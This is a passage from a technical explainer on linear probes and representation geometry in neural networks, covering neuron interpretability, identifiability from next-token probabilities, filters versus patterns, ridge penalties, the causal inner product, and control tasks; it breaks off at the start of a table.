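The network's neurons are another candidate for its natural units. A neuron here is a single unit in the hidden layer of an MLP. The nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so rotating the layer would generally change the network's output in a way that later weights could not undo. Reordering the neurons does not change the output, and in some networks neither does scaling a neuron's input weights up and its output weights down. The architecture therefore determines the neuron axes about as well as ICA determines its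 sources, with no assumption about the data, but this does not show that each axis corresponds to one concept.

For years, the standard view was that individual neurons do not correspond to single concepts. For example, a well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular largely as a way to separate these concepts.

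Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The paper estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A neuron has two poles because its positive and negative activations are counted separately.) On this view, many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

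The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one examines and on what one counts as a single job, as Cammarata acknowledges. If loosely related jobs count as one, almost any neuron could appear to do a single job. Tests that do not rely on this judgement are therefore more convincing.

In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that another model, given a written description of a neuron, could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, they found some neurons with unrelated functions.

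inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the first of these tests to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. The number needed rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, because the larger models have so many more neurons. A prediction can thus depend on a small share of the neurons and still be hard to trace.

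Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Judged by its inputs, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B mixes unrelated subjects, because it activates on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it promotes the name "John".

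Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network, the principal components of the activations are more interpretable than the neurons and capture the network's function more completely. This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding that AlexNet's units detect more concepts than randomly rotated ones do, since the units may be better than random axes without being the best axes.

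Together these studies are strong evidence that neurons are better than arbitrary axes in current language models. They are less useful for identifying a unique probe direction, because most probes read the residual stream, which has no neurons. Each neuron writes to the stream along a fixed direction, but a layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons and the stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so many different combinations of neurons could produce the same probe direction. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so there may be no single neuron for a probe to match.

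### What next-token training fixes

We can also start from a model's outputs and ask how much they reveal about its representations. A language model turns a text x into a final activation f(x), called its embedding, and has a vector g(y), called an unembedding, for every token y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If we pick any token y₀ as a reference and write g₀(y) for g(y) − g(y₀), then

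log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·g₀(y)

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) showed that if two models with the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions d give identical next-token probabilities for every text, their embeddings must match up to an invertible linear map, provided that a diversity condition holds. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) states this condition as the requirement that the embeddings of all texts together span all d dimensions, and that the vectors g₀(y) of all tokens do too. Every direction then has a nonzero component in some text's embedding and affects some token's probability.

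The proof takes only a few lines. Choose d tokens whose g₀ vectors are linearly independent and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix G. Let G̃ be the matrix for the same tokens in the second model, whose embeddings are f̃(x). Both models assign the same probabilities, so

G f(x) = G̃ f̃(x)

and therefore

f(x) = M f̃(x), where M = G⁻¹G̃

The same M applies to every text. It is invertible because the first model's embeddings span the whole space. The vectors g₀ must change by M⁻ᵀ (the inverse of M, transposed) for the products f(x)·g₀(y) to stay the same.

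The impossibility result for nonlinear mixtures assumes we see only the distribution of the data. It does not apply here, even though the network computing f is highly nonlinear, because the output probabilities also provide thousands of known values for every text, each a linear function of the embedding. The remaining ambiguity is still larger than in ICA. M can rotate, stretch and shear the space, so the outputs do not identify individual axes.

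Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models that fail the diversity condition or have different numbers of dimensions. For these models, only the parts of the embeddings that affect the output have to match. Suppose a model's embeddings fill three dimensions while its g₀ vectors all lie in a plane. The component of the embedding at right angles to that plane has no effect on any probability. Another model could distort this component in any way without changing its outputs, but a probe could still read it.

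### The "all or none" theorem

People often find that similar properties are linearly decodable in different language models. Marconato and colleagues ask when this has to happen. They consider a text s followed by a query q, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents the query linearly if it satisfies

f(s followed by q) = A f(s) + a

for some fixed matrix A and vector a, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. A linear probe on the text alone can then predict how the model would divide its probability between "yes" and "no" if someone asked the question. The probe's weights are Aᵀ(g("yes") − g("no")).

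The theorem is that if one model has this property, so does every model with the same next-token distribution. The diversity condition is sufficient for this. Without it, the result holds only if the property involves just the parts of the embeddings that affect the output, since another model with the same distribution could distort the rest.

The theorem implies that if two models behave identically, either both have a final-layer probe of this kind or neither does, even if they were trained from different random seeds. The theorem concerns the answer the model would give, which may differ from the truth, and it does not explain why a model would represent any query linearly.

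### Probes after a linear change

Suppose a linear map M changes every activation h into Mh. A probe with weights w then needs the weights M⁻ᵀw to give the same scores:

(M⁻ᵀw)·(Mh) = w·h

M therefore preserves linear decodability but not the angles between directions. In the following example, M replaces the second coordinate of each activation with the second minus the first.

| | Before | After |
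|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Weights of probe A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Weights of probe B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Score of probe A | 2 | 2 |
| Score of probe B | 3 | 3 |
| Angle between the probes | 90° | 45° |

If A detected truth and B detected sentiment, we might say that the first model represents truth and sentiment at right angles, but the second model would behave identically without representing them that way. The right angle may still be evidence of how training shaped the first model, but we can't infer the angle from the model's outputs.

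If a probe's weights are parallel to g("yes") − g("no") in one model, the corresponding vectors are also parallel in the other, because both are multiplied by M⁻ᵀ. A feature's pattern is multiplied by M instead, so the angle between it and the probe's weights can change.

Retraining the probe after the change would recover these new weights if the fit uses ordinary least squares with more examples than dimensions. With a penalty on the length of w, this still holds for a rotation but can fail if the change stretches the space. Stretching makes the penalty smaller for some directions than for others, so the retrained probe may give different scores.

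In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) argue from this that a family of probes should be able to give the same scores after any invertible linear change of the representation, plus a constant shift that output-layer biases can absorb. Linear probes with a constant term can do this, but probes restricted to a few coordinates cannot, because a property readable from three coordinates in one model may be spread over thousands in another that behaves identically.

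Under the diversity condition, the vectors g₀(y) span the space, so we can write any probe direction w on the final embedding as a weighted sum of them. The probe's score is then a weighted sum of the log probability ratios log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)], plus the probe's constant. Anything a linear probe finds in the final embedding is therefore already in the full list of next-token probabilities, although it may not be apparent from the most likely token.

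It also follows that moving the embedding along *any* direction changes some token's probability. So at the final layer, a change in output alone is no evidence that the network uses a direction for the intended feature.

### Other layers and real models

These results apply to the final embedding, after any rescaling and just before the model computes its output scores. Most probes use earlier layers. The birth-year probe on Llama-2-7B, for instance, used layer 8 of 32. The output probabilities do not determine the activations in earlier layers up to a linear map, because two networks can compute the same final embeddings in different nonlinear ways.

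Saurez, Lee and Har argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) that earlier layers face a similar constraint because attention also reads the residual stream through linear maps. They prove that if a linear map can recover a feature, the relevant information must lie in the same subspace in every context. The proof assumes that the feature is linearly recoverable, so it doesn't show which features are.

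They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with a small MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle and the probe succeeded. A network can therefore use information that a linear probe largely misses if the part that reads it is nonlinear. The same could happen in the middle layers of a language model, which feed into MLPs as well as attention.

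The theorem also requires exactly equal output distributions, which separately trained models never have. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version: if two models' output scores are close, their final embeddings are close to linearly related. How close depends on the output layer, because the embeddings can differ greatly along a direction that barely affects any score. A feature with little influence on the next token could therefore be linearly decodable in one model but not in another with nearly the same behaviour.

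Real models are more alike in one respect than the theory requires. Marconato and colleagues note that plots of language-model representations often show parallel differences, such as those from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest". Without the diversity condition, models with equal outputs need not share this pattern across the whole space. The pattern may be common because the condition usually holds in practice, or because the training method or architecture favours some representations over others that would produce the same text.

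## Why a probe's weights need not point along the feature

Even with correct labels and unlimited data, a probe's weights can point well away from the direction in which the feature moves the activations. This is because the weights must both pick up the feature and cancel anything else that would disturb the score. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place.

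Their simplest example has two measurement channels. Channel 1 records a signal s plus a heartbeat d, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights, called the filter, are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, although channel 2 contains none of the signal. The pattern is (1, 0) because a change in the signal moves only channel 1.

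The sign of a weight can also mislead. If channel 2 also picked up half of the signal, the weights (1, −1) would still remove the heartbeat, and channel 2 would have a negative weight even though it rises with the signal. A channel can carry the signal and still have a weight of zero if it is only a noisier copy of another channel.

### A large weight on an uninformative channel

In Haufe and colleagues' second example there are two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each class is a Gaussian cloud. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so channel 2 has the same average in both classes and carries no class information. Both clouds have the covariance matrix

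Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The best linear classifier nevertheless gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

| Weights | Class means of the score | Variance within a class | Correlation with the label | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ±1.5 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 6.9% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 | about 50% |
| (1, 2) | ±1.5 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.0% |

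The 0.04 comes from a finite sample, since the class means imply a correlation of exactly 0.

Adding channel 2 cuts the variance within each class by more than half, though it does nothing to separate the class means. Within a class, the two channels have a correlation of −0.77, so when noise raises channel 1, it usually lowers channel 2. Adding twice channel 2 therefore cancels much of the noise in channel 1.

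The optimal weights follow from the formula for a Gaussian. The log density of a class with mean μ is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) plus a constant. When we subtract one class's log density from the other's, the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x cancels because both classes have the same Σ, which leaves

log [p(x | +) / p(x | −)] = xᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ + constant

where Δμ is the difference between the class means. The weights of this linear discriminant are therefore

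w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is (3, 0) and Σ⁻¹ is [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02] divided by 0.063, so w is (7.1, 14.3), which is proportional to (1, 2). Logistic regression and least squares give the same direction in this example. Logistic regression models the log odds as linear in x, which is correct here, and least squares differs from the discriminant only in the length of w.

### From the filter back to the pattern

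Multiplying the discriminant's weights by Σ undoes the inverse and returns the mean difference:

Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ

For w = (1, 2) the product is (1.02 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (0.42, 0), which points along channel 1, as it should.

Haufe and colleagues prove a general version for any set of linear scores. For a single probe, each entry of the pattern is the covariance of the corresponding activation coordinate with the score, divided by the variance of the score. This is the slope from regressing that coordinate on the score. The proof assumes that the part of the activations that the score doesn't explain is uncorrelated with the score.

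If the probe is an ordinary least-squares fit, each coordinate's covariance with the score equals its covariance with the label. For a yes-or-no label, that covariance is proportional to the difference between the coordinate's two class means. Subtracting one class mean from the other therefore gives the same direction as fitting a probe and converting its weights.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies this distinction to concept activation vectors, directions that represent a concept inside a network. It proposes using patterns for these vectors instead of the usual classifier weights. One of its toy examples changes only the units of measurement. If we multiply channel 1 of Haufe and colleagues' example by 10, the pattern still points along channel 1, but the best weights become proportional to (1, 20). The angle between filter and pattern grows from 63°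 to 87°, although the classes are exactly as separable as before.

The filter and the pattern point in the same direction for every feature only if the activations vary equally in all directions. For a single feature, they do if the pattern is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, meaning that multiplying the pattern by the matrix can change its length but not its direction.

### Which direction matters to later layers

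Suppose a later component of the network reads the activation linearly, with weights r. If the feature changes by δ, the activation changes by δ times the pattern, and the component's input changes by δ times the dot product of r and the pattern. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, conclude that the feature has no effect on such a component exactly when r is perpendicular to the pattern. The angle between r and the probe's weights does not determine whether the feature affects the component.

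In the two-channel example, a component with r = (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.89 with the probe's weights, but its average input is the same for both classes. A component with r = (2, −1) is at right angles to the probe's weights, but its average input differs by 6 between the classes. Someone who compares a probe's weights with those of later components can therefore conclude that a component uses the feature when it doesn't, or overlook one that does.

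The network may still use the filter. A neuron that detects the class receives the same noise as the probe, so training may well give it weights close to (1, 2).

In this example, the probe's weights are a poor direction for changing the feature. Pushing an activation from the mean of the negative class, (−1.5, 0), along the weights, (1, 2), until the probe's score equals the average for the positive class gives (−0.9, 1.2). Channel 1 is still on the negative side, and channel 2 is about three standard deviations from its mean. The probe would classify this activation as positive, but it resembles neither class. Pushing along the pattern instead gives (1.5, 0), the mean of the positive class.

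Fel and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of direction: the encoder's weights are filters, and the decoder's columns are patterns.

### Sampling noise and the ridge penalty

So far we have assumed that the covariances are known exactly. Estimating them from a finite sample adds a second reason for the weights to point away from the feature. Emneby and colleagues analyse this effect for regression probes with a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the squared length of w to the squared error.

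The analysis uses the principal components of the activations. Their coordinates are uncorrelated in the data, so we can work out the weight on each component separately. If z is an example's coordinate on one component and f is its target value, both with their means subtracted, the best weight minimises the sum of (wz − f)² over all n examples, plus λw². Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

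where cov is the sample covariance between the component and the target, and σ² is the component's variance.

Now suppose that a component has nothing to do with the target. Its covariance in a finite sample will still not be exactly zero. The typical size is σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, the weight on the component is then typically

σ_f / (σ√n)

which becomes larger as the component's own variation becomes smaller.

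The table below uses the birth-year probe's 8,000 examples and a target with standard deviation 1. The first component has a real correlation of 0.3 with the target, and the other rows show what sampling noise alone would typically produce.

| Component | Standard deviation σ | Covariance with the target | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real signal | 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
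| Noise only | 160 | 1.79 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Noise only | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Noise only | 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 0.0009 |
| Noise only | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the component with a standard deviation of 0.01 has more than seven times the weight of the real one. Many components with moderately low standard deviations would distort the probe's direction just as much. With 1,000 like the one in the fourth row, the probe's direction would be about 88° from the real component.

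The effect on predictions is much smaller. Each noise component adds variation of about σ_f/√n to the score, whatever its σ. The components with small σ, which dominate the probe's direction, therefore reduce accuracy no more than those with large σ.

Some evidence suggests that real activations resemble this picture. In Llama-2-7B, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Some of these covariances may still be nonzero. A weak but real correlation on a low-variance component also produces a large weight, and collecting more data would not remove that weight.

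The penalty prevents the blow-up because the divisor cannot fall below λ/n, which is 1.25 in the table. But it also shrinks the weights on low-variance components that matter. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports that concept directions in activation space avoided the directions of greatest variance in all 17 models tested when compared with a uniform baseline, and in 13 of the 17 when compared with a stricter baseline of matched random directions. Low variance alone is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a direction as noise.

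### From the probe to the mean difference

As the ridge penalty λ grows, the term λ/n outweighs every variance, and the weights become proportional to the channels' covariances with the label. For a yes-or-no label, the weights then point along the difference between the two class means. In the two-channel example, the ridge weights are proportional to (0.15 + λ/n, 0.30), so the second weight shrinks relative to the first as λ grows.

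| λ/n | Weights proportional to | Angle from the pattern | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 63° | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | 45° | 0.89 |
| 1 | (1, 0.26) | 15° | 0.85 |
| 10 | (1, 0.03) | 2° | 0.83 |

The probe loses some accuracy as it turns towards the pattern. Fel and colleagues describe this trade-off using R², which measures how well the score along a direction predicts the label, and the variance of the activations along that direction. Among directions of equal length, the least-squares probe has the highest R², and the mean difference has the highest product of R² and variance. If we kept increasing the importance of variance, we would reach the first principal component, which does not depend on the labels. Even a large ridge penalty never takes the probe that far, because a component that doesn't covary with the target gets no weight, however much it varies.

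In a finite sample, however, a high-variance component will have some covariance with the label by chance. The component with a standard deviation of 160 in the earlier table has a covariance of 1.79 from noise alone, three times that of the real signal. That size is realistic, since the largest principal component in Emneby and colleagues' data has a variance of 25,570, or a standard deviation of about 160. Low-variance components thus distort the unpenalised probe, while high-variance ones distort the mean difference. A moderate penalty limits both errors, so there is reason to expect it to do better than either extreme.

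### Fewer examples than dimensions

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the least-squares solution is not unique. Consider two activations in three dimensions, (1, 0, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0, 0) with label −1. The weights (1, a, b) give both examples the correct score for any a and b, so a probe with weights (1, 10, −7) fits as well as one with weights (1, 0, 0).

More generally, if we add to w any vector orthogonal to every training activation, the training scores don't change. With 200 linearly independent activations in 4,096 dimensions, these vectors form a 3,896-dimensional space. A probe can then fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, so a perfect fit is almost no evidence that w points along the feature.

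The fitting method determines which of these solutions the probe uses. Logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution when the classes are perfectly separable, because doubling the weights always improves the fit. A ridge penalty gives a unique solution for each λ, but the direction changes with λ. Pahde and colleagues found that filters depended on the penalty and the random seed, especially with little data.

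The mean difference involves no such choice, but it can still be inaccurate. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation 1, and the true pattern has length 5. With 100 examples per class, the error in the estimated mean difference has length about 9, so the estimate points about 61° away from the true pattern. With 10,000 examples per class, the angle is about 10°.

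### Leakage from correlated concepts

More data will not help the mean difference if a second concept is correlated with the label. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for whether a statement is true and another for whether it is long, both with values of +1 or −1:

h = truth × (1, 0) + length × (0, 1) + noise

If true statements tend to be longer than false ones, the mean difference between them includes some of the length direction. Fel and colleagues show that the mean difference equals the pattern only if the concept varies independently of everything else in the data.

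A probe can do better because it can learn that the second coordinate varies for reasons unrelated to truth. The table gives both directions for noise with a variance of 0.1 in each coordinate, where the correct direction is (1, 0).

| Truth and length agree in | Mean difference | Error | Least-squares probe | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | (1, 0) | 0° | (1, 0) | 0° |
| 80% | (1, 0.6) | 31° | (1, 0.08) | 5° |
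| 95% | (1, 0.9) | 42° | (1, 0.31) | 17° |
| 100% | (1, 1) | 45° | (1, 1) | 45° |

The probe cancels most of the leakage if some true statements are short and some false ones are long. If every true statement is long and every false one is short, neither method can separate truth from length.

The probe's small remaining error comes from the noise, which makes the truth coordinate slightly unreliable. A statement's length therefore also helps predict whether it is true. Without noise, the probe would cancel length completely in every row but the last. With very strong noise, it would point along the mean difference.

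Weights that cancel the second concept need not point along the first. If the length direction were (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), a probe on noiseless activations would need weights perpendicular to that direction to cancel length, such as (0.8, −0.6), which is 37° from the truth direction.

Converting the filter to a pattern brings the leakage back. For a least-squares probe, the conversion always gives the activations' covariance with the label, which is (1, 0.6) again in the 80% row. Haufe and colleagues' theorem describes how the activations vary with the score in this dataset, where length varies with truth.

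A better remedy is to choose data in which the concepts vary separately. To find the direction for the background of a bird photograph, Fel and colleagues used 64 birds, showed each on both land and water, and averaged the differences. This cancels whatever belongs to the bird, but not anything that always changes with the background, such as the amount of blue in the picture.

### The causal inner product

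In a language model's final layer, a reading direction predicts which value of a concept the next token will have, while adding a writing direction to the final embedding changes that value and nothing else. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a way to calculate writing directions from reading directions without collecting any activations.

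Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of tokens that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". If the concept is linear, the differences between the paired unembedding vectors, such as g("queen") − g("king"), all point along one direction r. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are then proportional to f(x)·r, where f(x) is the embedding of the text so far. So r acts as a probe, but correlations in the text do not affect it because it comes from the vocabulary. They point out that if French texts were more often about men, an ordinary probe for French could also learn that correlation.

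Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. For example, gender can vary independently of the choice between English and French, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. A concept's writing direction p must raise that concept's log odds and leave those of every causally separable concept unchanged, so p·r must be positive when r is the concept's own reading direction and zero when r is the reading direction of a causally separable concept.

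In two dimensions, suppose the reading direction for gender is (1, 0) and the reading direction for capital letters is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the embedding would make both "queen" and "King" more likely relative to "king", because (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with both reading directions. The correct writing direction for gender is (1, −1), which has a dot product of 1 with the gender direction and 0 with the capitalization direction.

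A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. It replaces the ordinary product of two reading directions, r₁ᵀr₂, by r₁ᵀMr₂ for some matrix M. If this is zero for every pair of separable concepts, then Mr satisfies the conditions for a writing direction. Park and colleagues choose M to be the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary, which gives

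p = Cov(g)⁻¹ r

In the example, suppose each token's unembedding vector is a random multiple of (1, 0) plus a random multiple of (1, 1), where the two multipliers are independent and each has variance 1. The covariance is then [2, 1; 1, 1], and its inverse is [1, −1; −1, 2]. Multiplying (1, 0) by this inverse gives (1, −1).

The formula resembles the discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, which uses the covariance of the activations to turn a pattern into a filter. Park and colleagues instead turn a filter into a pattern, using the covariance of the unembedding vectors, which read the activation.

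### What the formula assumes

The derivation requires as many mutually separable concepts as the embedding has dimensions. It also assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary when every token is weighted equally, regardless of how often it appears in text. Even under these assumptions the inner product is not unique, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among the remaining candidates. The choice matters less for the concepts in the assumed set, because every candidate gives them the same writing directions up to length.

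The restriction to the final layer and the need for pairs of single tokens are more serious limitations. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, notes that it is unclear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy with such pairs. A pair can also differ in more than one concept. For example, "king" and "queen" are playing cards as well as monarchs.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B. For 26 of them, the differences between paired tokens aligned with the direction estimated from the other pairs much better than differences between random tokens did. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Adding the writing direction for gender after prompts such as "Long live the" raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but did not change the odds of "King" against "king".

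The near-orthogonality is weak evidence. The causal inner product is the ordinary inner product after whitening, a transformation that gives the unembedding vectors equal variance in every direction. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal, including words for joy and sadness, categories of randomly chosen words, and concepts in a model with untrained unembeddings. Even without whitening, random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

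The unchanged odds of "King" add little to this. At the final layer, adding p changes the log odds between tokens y and y′ by p·(g(y) − g(y′)) for any prompt. For "King" and "king", this product is the same causal inner product that was already near zero. The agreement between word pairs is better evidence, since random vectors would not line up.

A later method by the same group whitens the activations themselves before estimating concept vectors. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested it on 120 pairs, each consisting of a mathematical concept and a broader concept that contains it. The reported figures imply that the two vectors in a pair had a cosine of only about 0.09, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated concepts, so whitening had removed nearly all trace of the relationship.

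The ordinary inner product may also be more useful than the theory suggests. Training does not determine it, but *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can still favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal in the ordinary sense. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) uses information geometry, which measures the distance between two embeddings by how much their output probabilities differ, to derive a way to steer with an ordinary linear probe. It proves that this method changes the target concept with the least possible effect on others.

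## Control tasks and other checks on decoding

A probe can score well because the activations represent a feature in an accessible way, or because the probe is powerful enough to learn the task from its training labels. A control task helps to tell these explanations apart by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method for part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe sorts each word of a sentence into one of 45 categories, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

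### Random labels for words

They build the control task and compute the result as follows.

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw a random tag, using the frequencies of the real tags.
2. Give every occurrence of that word the same tag, whatever the sentence. "Run" might become an adverb everywhere, though it is really sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb.
3. Train a probe of the same design on these labels and test it on new sentences.
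4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

Each word keeps the same random tag wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed by identifying the word and memorising its tag. If each occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could do better than chance on new sentences, and the control would not measure how much a probe can memorise.

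Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer above the word vectors in ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help. Selectivity with dropout was 4.1.

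A linear probe can also memorise, as the 71.2% shows. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks do not suit its probe for counting characters, partly because a single linear layer has so little capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang's result is a reason to test that claim about capacity, although their linear probe had 45 sets of weights and so could memorise more than a probe for a yes-or-no label, which has only one.

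### What the control accuracy depends on

The control task's result depends on the activations as well as on the probe it was meant to measure. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on real tags in ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than in the first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe with both the real tags and the control task.

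Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset all the weights of GPT-2 to random values. A linear probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and a multilayer probe's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. The probe designs were the same, so accuracy on random tags depends on the network's weights as well as the probe.

Low selectivity can therefore mean that the activations preserve word identity very well. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for two grammatical properties, a word's depth in the sentence's tree and its distance from the word it depends on. The random labels depended only on the word, while the real ones depended more on context. In the study's tasks on short word sequences, selectivity was instead inflated. No test sequence had appeared in training, so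 the control probe did worse than predicting the average, and subtracting its negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. Anyone reporting selectivity should give both scores as well as the difference.

A control also has to preserve any shortcut in the data that a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted success from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Some positions had higher success rates, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke any link between activations and success within a position. All 50 real probes beat this control. The average margin on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.284 in AUROC, the probability that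 a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

A probe that detects a correlate of a property can still have high selectivity, meaning it is far more accurate on the real labels than on random ones. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

### Information and effort

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the idea behind control tasks. They measure a representation by its mutual information with the tags, which is the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the tags. The network's layers cannot add to this information, and they lose none of it if the sentence is recoverable from the activations:

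I(tags; sentence) ≥ I(tags; activations) ≥ I(tags; recovered sentence) = I(tags; sentence)

All four quantities must be equal. On this view, a representation that encodes the tags is no different from a probe that has learned to tag, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. Pimentel and colleagues add that a simple lookup table is the best solution to a control task, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

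Pimentel and colleagues propose comparing the full activation with a version that keeps only the word's identity. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. A word vector that ignores context reduces it to 0.39 bits, and an activation from the language model BERT reduces it to 0.23. BERT's context therefore adds 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages they studied, the estimated gain was zero or negative, though in theory it can't be negative. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from limited data.

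So even their own estimates reflect how easy the information is to extract, which they recommend that future work define more rigorously. For linear probes, this concession matters more than the theorem, because a linear probe measures how easily information can be extracted, not how much there is.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe they share assigns the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99.

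At first they have no trained probe, so Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without one. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to send the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe trained on earlier portions)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over all later labels. A probe that learns from few examples soon makes the remaining labels cheap to send, so the total is small. A probe that has to memorise each word keeps paying for new ones.

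| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
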